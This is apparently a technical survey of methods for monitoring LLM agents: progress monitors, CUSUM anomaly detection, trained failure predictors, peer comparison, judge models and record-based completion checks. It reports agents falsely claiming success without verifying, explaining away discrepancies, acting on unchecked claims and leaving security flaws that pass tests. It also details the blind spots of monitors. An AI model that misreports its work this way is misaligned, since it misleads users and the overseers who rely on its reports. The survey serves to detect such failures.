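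While the code doesn't compile, the number of compiler errors is a better measure of progress than the number of passing tests. The monitor could raise an alarm after 15 steps without either a new high in passing tests or a new low in compiler errors, with the low counted from when the code last broke. The longest such gap in the table is 12 steps, from step 26 to step 38, so the healthy agent would not trigger the alarm. The livelocked agent, whose code always compiles and whose count of passing tests never changes, would trigger it at step 15. A longer limit, such as 60 steps without a new high in passing tests, would catch an agent that keeps breaking and repairing the code.

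Temporary setbacks are normal. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Successful runs differed from failed ones in how the agent reacted. Before the point of no return, the agent responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs.

However, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) suggests that broken tests seldom recover after a long wait. It gave coding agents series of 20 requests on the same code. Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point passed again, typically within one or two requests. These delays are measured in whole requests, so they can't be used to set N.

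A language model can recognize progress that no single number captures, such as ruling out a possible cause. In *DUPLEX* (2026), a code-repair system, a model reviews the last 15 steps every five steps. The model counts new evidence or a better understanding of the fault as progress, even if the bug remains. It lets the run continue by default and considers returning to an earlier state only for strictly repeated errors, sustained drift from the task or damage to the code that the agent hasn't repaired.

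*TokenEconomizer* (2026) calls its judge only after a simpler rule triggers. The judge receives a summary of the last 24 actions and instructions to treat changing failures and a narrowing problem as progress. The summary leaves out file contents and the task description, which keeps it short, but without the task the judge is unlikely to detect that the agent is solving the wrong problem. The judge also receives a comparison of the run's length with the usual length for that code base, which could count against agents on hard tasks.

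### Learning what healthy runs look like

Each kind of task needs its own progress measure. An alternative is a monitor that learns what healthy runs look like and flags runs that differ. Dubey (2026) built one in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* and tested it mainly on small local models, with some runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The basic version describes each step with 43 numbers. Thirty-two are compressed counts of the three-character sequences in the step's text. Four measure how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. The other seven record the type of action, the time taken, the length of the output and whether there was an error. Later versions include tool results in the text and add other numbers, such as the similarity between the current step and the original task.

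An echo-state network then predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. Its internal connections are random and fixed, and only its output layer is fitted to healthy runs. Fitting takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a conventional recurrent network.

The monitor divides each prediction error by the typical error in healthy runs and squares the result. If the typical error for one of the numbers is 0.2 and the current error is 0.6, the ratio is 3 and the score is 9. To get the final score, z, the monitor takes the largest score for the step, averages this over several networks and rescales it so that an ordinary healthy step scores around zero.

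A single high z can be harmless, and a failing agent may produce only slightly raised values. The monitor therefore adds them up with the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

The sum S starts at zero. At each step the monitor adds z and subtracts a fixed allowance κ, so ordinary variation doesn't build up. The sum can't go below zero, so a long healthy period doesn't delay a later alarm. In the invented run below, κ is 0.5, the alarm threshold is 4 and the agent starts to fail at step 5.

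| Step | z | z − κ | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.4 (alarm) |

No single z exceeds 1.5, so a rule that flags individual steps with z above 3 would never have fired. If z averages μ after the failure starts, the alarm takes about threshold/(μ − κ) steps. Here μ is about 1.23, which gives 4/0.73, or between five and six steps. If μ is below κ, the sum keeps falling back to zero and an alarm is unlikely. This makes slow drift away from the goal hard to detect. Each step is predictable from the one before, so z stays low, and every monitor of this type that Dubey tested missed the drift.

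Dubey keeps separate sums for the text, the word probabilities and the action data, and raises an alarm when the highest exceeds a threshold. With a single sum, the 39 other numbers could hide a change in the four word-probability numbers. To set the threshold, Dubey records the highest sum in each of a set of healthy runs and picks a value that would have triggered an alarm in only a small share of them, such as 5%.

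### What the monitor caught

Dubey deliberately caused failures in live agents and measured how many the monitor detected in each of nine datasets. Not every dataset included every kind of failure.

| Failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48% to 100% |
| Cascading tool errors | 17% to 100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine datasets |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66% to 86% in four of five datasets |
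| Malformed data from a tool | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document from a search | 0% to 20% |

The monitor detects changes in what the agent does well but often misses bad data. Adding measurements of tool results, such as their relevance to the query, raised overall detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59%.

None of these failures is quite the same as livelock. An agent that is repairing the wrong function still makes edits, runs tests and spends about the usual time on each step, so its metrics may look normal. This kind of monitor can supplement a progress measure but can't replace one.

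Failures that arose on their own were also harder to detect than planted ones. Dubey ran 30 tasks with an unusually high randomness setting and no planted faults, and 11 failed. The monitor's scores separated failed runs from healthy ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.31 to 0.42). Even after calibration on runs with the same setting, the monitor flagged 36% of healthy runs. Simple checks of the finished work caught most of the failures.

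The cumulative sum needs time to grow, so the monitor does better when the agent keeps running after the failure starts. Dubey compared the echo-state monitor with a simpler detector that scores each step without a learned model of the steps before it. The echo-state monitor caught 9 percentage points more of the failures when at most three steps were left after the failure started, 14 points more with four to eight steps left, and 40 points more with nine or more. The 1,002 runs in this comparison may include simulated ones, since a figure from a related analysis includes them.

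A change of model can make the calibration useless. Dubey calibrated the monitor on Qwen 2.5 and applied it to Llama 3.1 with the same tasks, tools and planted failures. The AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC was 0.885. An operator who changes the model, tools or sampling settings has to recalibrate on new healthy runs before relying on the alarms. Some providers withhold word probabilities, but removing them left the AUROC unchanged.

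Dubey also reports a recall of 71% and an AUROC of 0.872, but these come from a simulation in which a program generated each step's numbers without running a language model. The simulation shows that the monitor can find patterns Dubey built into the data, but not that real agents produce those patterns.

### Comparison with a language-model judge

An alternative is to have a second language model judge every step. Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in this role on 161 different prompts. It caught 55% of failures (95% confidence interval 44% to 65%) and had a false-alarm rate of 5%. It caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases of corrupted content. On the same dataset, the monitor caught every case of corrupted content.

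The monitor takes less than a millisecond per step, so it could run all the time and call the judge only when needed. Dubey simulated this combination, first assuming a judge that catches 90% of failures with 2% false alarms. The combination caught 82% as many failures as judging every step, with 8% of the calls. With the judge's measured accuracy, it caught only 43% as many as judging every step, with 6% of the calls.

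### Monitors trained on failed runs

Dubey's monitor learns only from healthy runs. An operator who has records of failed runs can train a monitor to recognize failure directly.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) labels its training data using only the final outcome of each run, so nobody has to find the step where a run went wrong. Its monitor turns every step into weighted word counts, sorts it into one of 16 or 32 learned event types and passes the sequence to a small recurrent network. The network estimates the chance that the run will end in failure within the next H steps. If a 20-step run failed and H is 3, the run is labelled as at risk from step 17 onward and as safe before that.

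With thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of about 10%, average recall ranged from 56% on web-browsing tasks to 93% on customer-service tasks. The choice of H affects how early the warning comes. On the customer-service tasks, an H of 3 caught 99.7% of failed runs, with an average of 17% of the run remaining. Predicting whether the run would fail at any later point caught only 88%, but with 55% of the run remaining. The actual false-alarm rates on these tasks were slightly over the target, at 11% to 13%.

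These results may not carry over to new tasks, because every task in the test data also appeared in the training data. A monitor trained to predict eventual failure could be relying partly on which tasks are hard, and so raise an alarm before the agent has made any mistake. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured performance on unseen tasks or agents.

*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter language model to find the decisive error, the earliest step at which a correction could still have led to success. After each step, the model reads the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm that names the faulty step and the responsible agent. Some of the training errors were planted in successful runs, and a group of language models located the rest by voting. Training starts with pairs of histories, one ending just before the error,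 where the correct response is "continue", and the other ending one step later, where it is "alarm". A second stage rewards answers closer to the correct step.

The trained model found the exact step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised false alarms in 2.4% of healthy ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model without this training, found the step almost as often, in 54.0% of failed runs, but raised false alarms in 43.2% of healthy ones. Small error rates add up when a judge checks every step. A 2% chance of a false alarm at each of 30 steps gives a 45% chance of at least one during the run, if the errors are independent.

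The 2.4% figure is probably too optimistic for real use, because Zhang and colleagues removed any successful run that contained an invalid tool call or a step that didn't fit its sub-goal. Most successful coding runs include an error and a recovery, so a deployed monitor would often have to recognize that an agent can still recover, and the test doesn't show how well it would do that.

Dubey's monitor did poorly on this dataset. Across 1,882 of the runs, its AUROC was 0.745, but with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught only 4.8% of failures. Most of the failed runs (61%) ended within three steps of the error, so the sum had little time to grow. Of the 7% that continued for nine or more steps after the error, the monitor caught 51%.

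| Monitor | Training data | Work per step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey | Healthy runs from the same setup | Under a millisecond | Needs recalibration when the model changes |
| PrefixGuard | Thousands of runs with known outcomes | A small network, with no language-model call | Untested on new tasks and agents |
| AgentForesight | About 2,300 runs, with the decisive error marked in the failed ones | One call to a 7-billion-parameter model | Tested on healthy runs without mistakes |

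### Comparing an agent with its peers

When several agents do similar work, a monitor can compare them. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looks for agents that still respond normally but whose work has become persistently worse, for example because of a faulty tool or a change in the underlying model. Other agents review each piece of work and score it from 0 to 1.

A low score alone may only mean that the task was hard. MeshHeal therefore subtracts the agent's score from the average score of healthy neighbors on the same type of task, and averages this shortfall over the agent's last eight pieces of work. It then compares the result x with the variation among healthy agents:

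z = (x − m) / max(m − p₂₅, 0.10)

In this formula, m is the median of the healthy neighbors' own average shortfalls and p₂₅ is their 25th percentile. Suppose an agent scores 0.30 below its neighbors on average, m is 0.02 and p₂₅ is −0.06. The spread m − p₂₅ is 0.08, so the minimum of 0.10 applies, and z is (0.30 − 0.02)/0.10 = 2.8. If z is at least 1.2, a committee must review all the agent's work. If z is at least 2 twice in a row, the agent stops getting normal work and gets only occasional test tasks, so that it can return if it recovers.

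Chen, Lin and colleagues tested this on groups of six agents, switching two in each group to a weaker model. In one experiment, MeshHeal took an average of 8 tasks to isolate one of the weakened agents and 12 to isolate the other. They also compared three detection rules on two pairs of strong and weak models. A fixed score threshold wrongly isolated all four healthy agents with one pair. A cumulative-sum rule wrongly isolated two healthy agents with that pair and missed a weakened agent with the other. The peer comparison made no mistakes with either pair, although six agents are too few to estimate its error rate.

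The method needs several pieces of work from each agent, so it can identify an agent that has become unreliable but not a single run that is stuck. It also depends on the other agents staying healthy. If all the agents use the same model and a faulty update makes them worse, their scores may fall together and the shortfall would stay near zero. Detecting this decline requires a fixed reference, such as a set of tasks with known answers that the agents repeat every day.

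## Checking an agent that says it has finished

A monitor can catch an agent that wrongly reports success only by comparing the agent's claim with what the agent did and the state it left behind. Inactivity timeouts and loop detection don't help, because the agent has already stopped.

An agent that fails and says so has reported honestly, unlike one that fails and claims success. *MCAIR* (2026) also draws this distinction. The hard part is telling false claims of success from true ones.

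Agents often say they have finished without checking. In *RUIBench* (2026), where coding agents control robots, 82.1% of Claude Code's failed runs and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim of completion. The agents made most of these false claims without looking at the scene again. The images they already had were usually enough to reveal the failure, since a separate model that saw only the last images the agent had received recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Telling the agent which of its actions had failed lowered the share of failed runs that ended in a claim of completion only from 87.5% to 81.2%, because a robot can carry out every movement correctly and still leave the object in the wrong place.

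Asking the agent to verify its own work doesn't solve the problem either. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs, 35 of which ended with a final report. In every report, the agent said it had verified all the requirements. The agents didn't have the grader's criterion, so they tested their work against a criterion they wrote themselves, and it passed. Three noticed a discrepancy but explained it away, for example as a defect in their own test code.

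An agent can also act on its own unchecked claim. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported seeing a page of reservation details without having captured the page. The agent then created two real calendar events from those details and told the user that the booking was complete.

### How often agents falsely report success

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani studied two sets of recorded runs. The first contains 9,876 customer-service runs by models from eight families. A program checked whether each run left the database in the state the task required, and 1,730 runs failed. Advani sorted these failures by searching the agent's closing message for certain phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a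 human" counted as an honest failure. Runs whose closing message contained both kinds or neither counted as ambiguous.

This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs. A human check of 200 runs from the first two groups matched the labels 91.5% of the time.

The second set contains 1,879 failed runs on tasks in personal apps, such as email, payments and music. The agent ends each task by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, so the label doesn't depend on wording. A run counts as a false success if the agent wrote "success" but the run failed the benchmark's tests.

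| Setting | Failed runs | Share that were false successes |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 393 | 45% |
| Retail customer service | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom customer service | 442 | 3% |
| Personal apps | 1,879 | 75.8% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state independently, which may discourage false claims. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because only one setting allowed this and it produced just 15 false successes. In the customer-service runs, the share of failures that were false successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

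The app figure comes from older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. It also excludes runs that ended without a status, as well as two agent designs that always wrote "success" when they finished, whatever the result.

### Judge models and simple text classifiers

The usual way to check a finished run is to have a second model read it and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judge models on about 200 customer-service runs, roughly half of them false successes and half real ones. The judges worked under five sets of instructions, including one that withheld the agent's closing message, one that supplied a checklist, and one that required a turn-by-turn review.

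The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message hidden, reached an AUROC of 0.640. Among judges that also received the full task specification, including the expected actions, the best score was 0.632.

Advani attributes this to confident language. Three of the judges rated runs with phrases like "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs with phrases like "I cannot". Some gap is reasonable, because an agent that admits failure has usually failed. Hiding the closing message is a more direct test. It raised Sonnet's score from 0.576 to 0.640 but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 0.573 to 0.551.

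Much simpler classifiers did better. They count the words and word pairs in a run, give more weight to rarer ones, and learn from labelled examples which ones go with false success. Two such classifiers scored 0.825 and 0.849 on tasks absent from the training data, while a neural network with 184 million parameters scored 0.827. One of the simple classifiers takes about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes about four seconds.

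Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches only 13%. That comparison is unfair to the judge because false successes were much more common in its test runs. The precision figures, 50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge, imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs (0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72) and about 45% of the judge's (0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13). At that rate, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs would catch only 22% of false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, and the classifier still scored 0.834 on the judges' test set.

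A more serious objection is that the method may be circular. Phrases in the closing message determined the labels, and the classifier then read the same message, so it might just have relearned the phrases. Advani ran three controls:

- Removing the 30 most informative words and phrases changed the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939.
- Training on everything except the closing message gave 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone.
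- In the app tasks, where the labels came from the status field and the classifier saw only the sequence of calls, it scored 0.953 on new tasks.

The first two controls make it unlikely that the classifier merely repeats the labelling rule. However, the first control allowed the same task to appear in both training and test data, so the classifier could have learned which tasks agents tend to fail. The scores of about 0.83 on new tasks are therefore a better guide to its performance.

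The third control's score of 0.953 measures only how well the classifier separates agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, because every app run in the test had failed. An operator can get that distinction from the status field. The judges' best score on these runs, 0.537, isn't evidence that they judge poorly, because a perfect judge would call every run incomplete and score 0.5.

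The classifiers also need examples from each new domain. When Advani trained one on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised it to 0.83. Half the flagged runs were false alarms at the 10% setting, so Advani recommends using the classifier to choose which runs a person should review, and checking the final state directly where the stakes are high.

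### What a judge needs to see

Judges can do much better when they have the right evidence and a specific question. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk and inserted a single fault into correct runs, so that every faulty run had a matching correct run. Four of the six kinds of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the agent's reply unchanged.

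A judge that read only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. It flagged the matching clean runs exactly as often, because the request and reply were identical in both, so these rates don't show that it could detect the faults. When the same model received every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

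That judge was poor at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies, and the judge caught one of them every time but the other three only once in 42 runs. In one case it checked all six steps, found them correct and accepted the sentence "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no such subscription appeared in the run. It also did worse on faults that nobody had planted. In 60 runs where a model controlled the agent, a repeat of the step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 runs that broke a rule or ended wrongly, and 4 of the other 47.

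In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best judge on each of five test sets was right 88% to 95% of the time. Some of these judges' errors came from tasks the agent had completed without visibly changing the screen, such as deleting a database entry. A database query can confirm a deletion that screenshots don't show.

### Checking the claim against records

An ordinary program can do much of this work without a judge. The check has three steps:

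1. Recompute every figure the agent states, using the tool results it received.
2. Confirm in the log that the agent made every call the task requires.
3. Query the files, database or outside service to see whether the requested change is there.

Dubey tested the first two steps against the telemetry monitor described earlier, using the same runs and labels.

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms |
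|---|---|---|
| Recomputed totals | 60% | 0 of 63 healthy runs |
| Recomputed totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Telemetry monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

These results are biased in favor of the checks, because Dubey wrote them after looking at failures in the same runs. Dubey then collected 120 runs on new tasks and applied the checks unchanged. Checking totals alone caught 54% of failures, and adding required calls raised this to 93%. There were no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. On Llama 3.1, the same checks caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms in 10 healthy runs, whereas the telemetry monitor needed recalibration for each model. The first two tests produced no false alarms in 127 healthy runs, but the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%.

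Even simpler checks are worth having. In the 30 high-randomness runs described earlier, seven of the 11 failures ended with an empty message or an unfinished tool call, and a five-line program caught all seven.

The third step must not change anything, so that the monitor can safely repeat it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends allowing three answers: true, false and unknown. "Unknown" is necessary because a change may take time to appear. If the monitor treats a delayed payment as a failed one, the agent may pay twice.

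Giving the agent the result of such a check can also correct its report. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), this reduced incorrect final claims by 28 percentage points across 144 matched pairs of runs. It made no difference for a GPT model that already reported its results cautiously.

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses a general version of the third step for desktop tasks. When the agent tries to finish, a second model receives only the original task and read access to the machine. It never sees the agent's history or explanation, so these can't influence its judgment. In one case, it found that only 8 of 14 events had reached the calendar, although a file in the downloads folder contained all 14.

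The check gave nine tasks a final verdict of "fail", and eight of those verdicts were correct. But it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. Yang and colleagues estimate that a check of files, locations and formats could have caught only 14 of the 68. Most of the rest contained wrong values or reasoning errors, and a checker that reads the source the same way the agent did is likely to make the same mistake.

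Recomputing has a similar limit. If a price service returns $73 instead of $37, a total recomputed from that price will match the agent's total, and both will be wrong. A log can show that the agent read the refund policy, but not that it understood it. Somebody also has to write the rules for each kind of task, and few requirements of an open-ended task, such as summarizing a report, are easy to express as rules.

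### Tools that return wrong answers

A tool can report success and still return a wrong result. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested the programming interfaces of 15 public research databases with requests that contained plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name. Eleven of the 15 ignored at least one mistake without returning an error. The chemistry database ChEMBL returned a count of 2,921,148 when the correct answer was 4,225.

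The agent can't detect this from the reply, which is well formed and has a plausible number. The harness can, by sending extra queries whose answers must add up. Suppose a catalog holds 150 tumor samples, of which 120 passed quality control and 30 did not. A working interface gives counts that satisfy

passed + not passed = all tumor samples

or 120 + 30 = 150. An interface that ignores the quality filter returns 150 for all three queries, and 150 + 150 is not 150. The check needs no knowledge of the correct count.

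Dip and colleagues built a test environment with deliberate faults of this kind and ran seven open models in it. Without protection, the agents gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a fault. Adding a judge model without access to the extra queries made little difference, even when the harness blocked the results the judge rejected. When the judge had access to the extra queries, it flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but the agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of those. After a warning, the agents' average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

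| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers, average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| None (no check) | 74.0% | 32% to 87% |
| The harness warns the agent | 70.1% | 19% to 87% |
| The harness warns the agent, and the instructions allow it to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% to 59% |
| The harness withholds the count and accepts only counts that pass | 1.7% | 0% to 3.7% |

Permission to abstain helped some models a lot and others much less, while enforcement worked for all of them. The same pattern held for three versions of GPT-5.6, which gave wrong counts in 59% to 89% of faulty runs without protection and in at most 1.4% with enforcement.

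Enforcement mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. In the faulty runs, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agent seldom found another way to get the right count. In runs without a fault, accuracy stayed the same. The check also misses any fault that keeps the sums consistent. Some of the six new kinds of fault did this, and across all six the check reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

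For real databases, a simpler rule worked as well as the full set of checks. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name for nine of the databases, and without checks, 89.8% of the answers were wrong. Rejecting any request with a filter that was not on the database's published list cut this to 21.0%, compared with 21.3% for the full set. With the full set, agents also often recovered, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%, probably because the rejection came with a list of valid names.

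Sending every request twice is a poor substitute for checking. It helps if the fault is temporary, but if the fault persists, the second request returns the same wrong answer. In one benchmark, it also caused an average of more than two duplicate bookings, payments or messages per run.

### Code that passes its tests

Tests are a direct check of the final state, but they cover only what their authors thought to test. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for code that worked but was insecure. They gave 150 security-related Python tasks to seven agent systems, which produced 1,030 usable runs, and checked the code at four levels:

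1. The code has valid syntax.
2. It passes the available functional checks, including any tests.
3. A program that scans code for known security weaknesses finds nothing serious.
4. A score for how easily an attacker could exploit the code stays below a set limit.

Code that passed the first two levels but failed the third or fourth counted as a possible silent failure. There were 252 such cases, and manual review confirmed 170 of them, about 17% of all runs.

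In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection. In 52, it introduced a new weakness, such as a password written into the code. In the other 36, it added a defense that an attacker could bypass. One agent had to repair a program that built a system command from user input. The agent renamed some variables and limited the input's length but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless input.

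Some of the systems included a reviewing agent, but it rarely flagged the problem. The weakness often began in the plan. In one case, the planning agent did not restrict which folder users could read from, the coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewer checked only that the feature worked. All the agents used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so they may have tended to miss the same problems. In 107 of the 170 cases, at least three of the seven systems left the same type of weakness in the same task.

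The 17% doesn't measure how often current agents write insecure code. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, Bai and colleagues chose tasks partly to find more examples of particular failures, and they didn't manually review code that passed all four levels. The cases do show that a completion check for code needs a separate test for each property that matters. The security scanner found the dangerous call, which more tests of normal behavior would have missed.

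### A completion check for a refund

Some conditions have to hold before the agent acts, because actions such as refunds are hard to reverse. In an example from *Agents as Software* (2026), an agent tries to issue a $127 refund. The harness blocks the call because the rules require the company to have received the return, and the customer has not yet shipped it.

Suppose the return later arrives. It contains everything in the order, one item at $90 and one at $37, and the policy deducts a 10% restocking fee. The agent issues the refund and tells the customer that it has returned $114.30 to their card. Before the harness marks the task as complete, it runs four checks:

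| Check | Evidence | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Required calls | Tool log | The agent identified the customer, looked up the order, read the policy, and confirmed receipt and eligibility, all before the refund |
| 2. Amount | Results of the order and policy calls | 90 + 37 − 12.70 = 114.30, the amount in the refund call |
| 3. Final state | A read-only query to the payment system | There is exactly one refund for order 4821, for $114.30, to the original card |
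| 4. Reply | Closing message, tool log and payment record | Every amount and action in the message matches a record |

The harness should repeat the first two checks just before the refund call, when it can still stop a mistake.

The third check can return "unknown" if the payment system hasn't yet recorded the refund. The harness then repeats the query, perhaps every minute for ten minutes. During this time, it lists the task as unverified and must not let the agent issue the refund again.

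In the fourth check, a program can compare the amounts, but recognizing claims about actions may require a language model. The model need only list the actions the message claims, and a program can then look for each one in the log. Mohammadi did not test a separate check like this, so an operator should first try it on replies with invented promises.

| What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent never issued the refund | Checks 2, 3 and 4 fail |
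| The agent refunded the right amount without checking eligibility | Check 1 fails, although the final state looks correct |
| The agent refunded $127 but told the customer $114.30 | Checks 2, 3 and 4 fail |
| The refund call timed out, the agent repeated it, and both went through | Check 3 fails |
| The agent also claimed to have cancelled a subscription | Check 4 fails |
| The order system returned $73 for the $37 item | All four checks pass |

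In the last case, the agent refunds 90 + 73 − 16.30 = $146.70, and all the records match. A fifth rule, that a refund can't exceed what the customer paid, would catch this error because the customer paid $127. It would not catch an error that makes the refund too small. If the order system returned $27 for the $37 item, the customer would receive $105.30 instead of $114.30, and all five checks would pass.

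## Finding failures that the surrounding system hides

An agent depends on a harness, a model provider, scheduled scripts and a channel for its messages. Any of these can fail while the agent's steps look normal and every monitor reports good health. A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing.

### Gray failure

In a gray failure, users experience problems but the system's failure detector reports that everything works. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes such failures in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and attributes them to "differential observability", meaning that the users and the detector observe different things.

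In one Azure case, a small program inside each virtual machine reported the machine's health to a central controller. If a virtual machine crashed, the controller restarted it. But when one lost its network connection, the program inside it still reported good health, so the controller did nothing while the customer couldn't log in.

| | All users are fine | At least one user has a problem |
|---|---|---|
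| Detector reports health | Healthy, or a minor hidden fault | Gray failure |
| Detector reports a fault | The system is tolerating the fault, or the alarm is false | Crash |

Automatic recovery can make a gray failure worse. In another Azure case, a storage server that was almost out of space crashed when it received new data. After each restart, the storage manager treated it as healthy and sent it more data. When the manager finally removed the server, the other servers had to store new copies of its data, and the problem spread to them.

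Redundancy also helps less with hidden failures than with crashes. A network routes around a dead switch but keeps sending traffic through one that drops some packets at random. A search that waits for answers from many servers may send traffic through every core switch, so adding switches makes a delay more likely. The risk also grows with each step an agent takes. If each of 30 tool calls has an independent 1% chance of returning bad data without an error, the chance of at least one bad result is 26%.

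Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a gray failure in 2026. On March 26, Anthropic released a change that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning on every later turn as well. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the agent kept working but increasingly without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool calls.

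The change had passed code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal use. Two other changes hurt quality for different groups of users in the same period, and the first complaints were hard to tell from normal variation. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. It had also stopped the server from reusing cached text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. An operator who tracked how much text came from the cache might have noticed the bug.

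Huang and colleagues recommend monitoring more signals than a heartbeat, combining reports from several components, following trends over time, and sending probes that imitate real users. For an agent, a probe could be a scheduled request with a known answer, sent through the same channel as user requests. Such probes would have missed the Claude Code bug if each one started a new session, because the bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour.

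### Checks that run the program's own operations

A check is more likely to hit the same fault as the program if it performs the same operations on the same data. Lou, Huang and Smith built a tool on this principle after studying 100 partial failures in five widely used server programs (*Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, 2020). In a partial failure, the process stays alive but some of its functions break.

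In 48 of the 100 cases, a function was stuck. In 17 it was very slow, and in 15 the program silently lost data or gave wrong results. Particular inputs, conditions in the environment or faults in other processes triggered 71 of the failures, which makes them hard to find before release. The median diagnosis took six days and five hours.

In one case, a network fault blocked ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other programs, while it was sending a copy of its data to another machine. It held a lock at the time, so requests to change data had to wait, although the process was still running.

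The tool, OmegaGen, builds a watchdog from a program's source code in five steps:

1. It finds the code that runs continuously and skips one-off tasks, such as creating a database.
2. Within that code, it selects operations that depend heavily on their surroundings, such as writing a file, using the network or waiting for a lock. It ignores sorting and arithmetic, which ordinary tests can check.
3. It removes everything else, leaving a much smaller program.
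4. It adds hooks to the original program that pass current data to the watchdog.
5. It adds code to catch errors and operations that take too long, by default more than four seconds.

The watchdog runs alongside the main program and must not disturb it. To imitate a write, the watchdog writes to a test file in the same folder, so it will usually encounter any disk fault that affects the main program. To imitate a read, it waits for the main program's result and uses that. If the main program is stuck on the read, the wait times out and reveals the hang.

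Lou and colleagues reproduced 22 real failures in six systems. The watchdogs detected 20, in a median of 4.2 seconds, and narrowed down the location of 18. The systems' own heartbeats detected none. The researchers also built four more advanced detectors for comparison. The best of these found 11 failures, and all four together found 14. The watchdogs reduced the systems' throughput by 5.0% to 6.6%.

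The result may be somewhat optimistic, because seven of the 22 failures came from the study that had guided the tool's design, and eight of the 20 detections relied on rules written for a particular system. The tool gave no false alarms in 12 hours of steady work, but under heavy load or harmless faults, up to 1.2% of checks gave one. Confirming each error with a second test cut this to at most 0.07%, which would still mean about 60 false alarms a day for a single check that runs every second.

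Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the watchdogs are poor at catching silent wrong results. The watchdogs also miss faults in operations that look harmless. In one missed case, a scheduler kept assigning work to a machine whose address it couldn't look up. The faulty function mainly built a data structure, so OmegaGen had left it out.

This approach suits an agent's harness, which is ordinary code, better than it suits the model. A watchdog in the harness could regularly write a small file in the agent's working folder, run a harmless command through the tool the agent uses, and request a one-word reply from the agent's model. It shouldn't repeat the agent's payments or emails.

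### Eight weeks of silent failures in one system

Wu's personal AI assistant runs on a single Mac, with about 40 scheduled jobs and models from eight providers. It uses OpenClaw to communicate through WhatsApp and Discord. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator looked healthy. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days.

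| What hid the failure | Incidents | Example |
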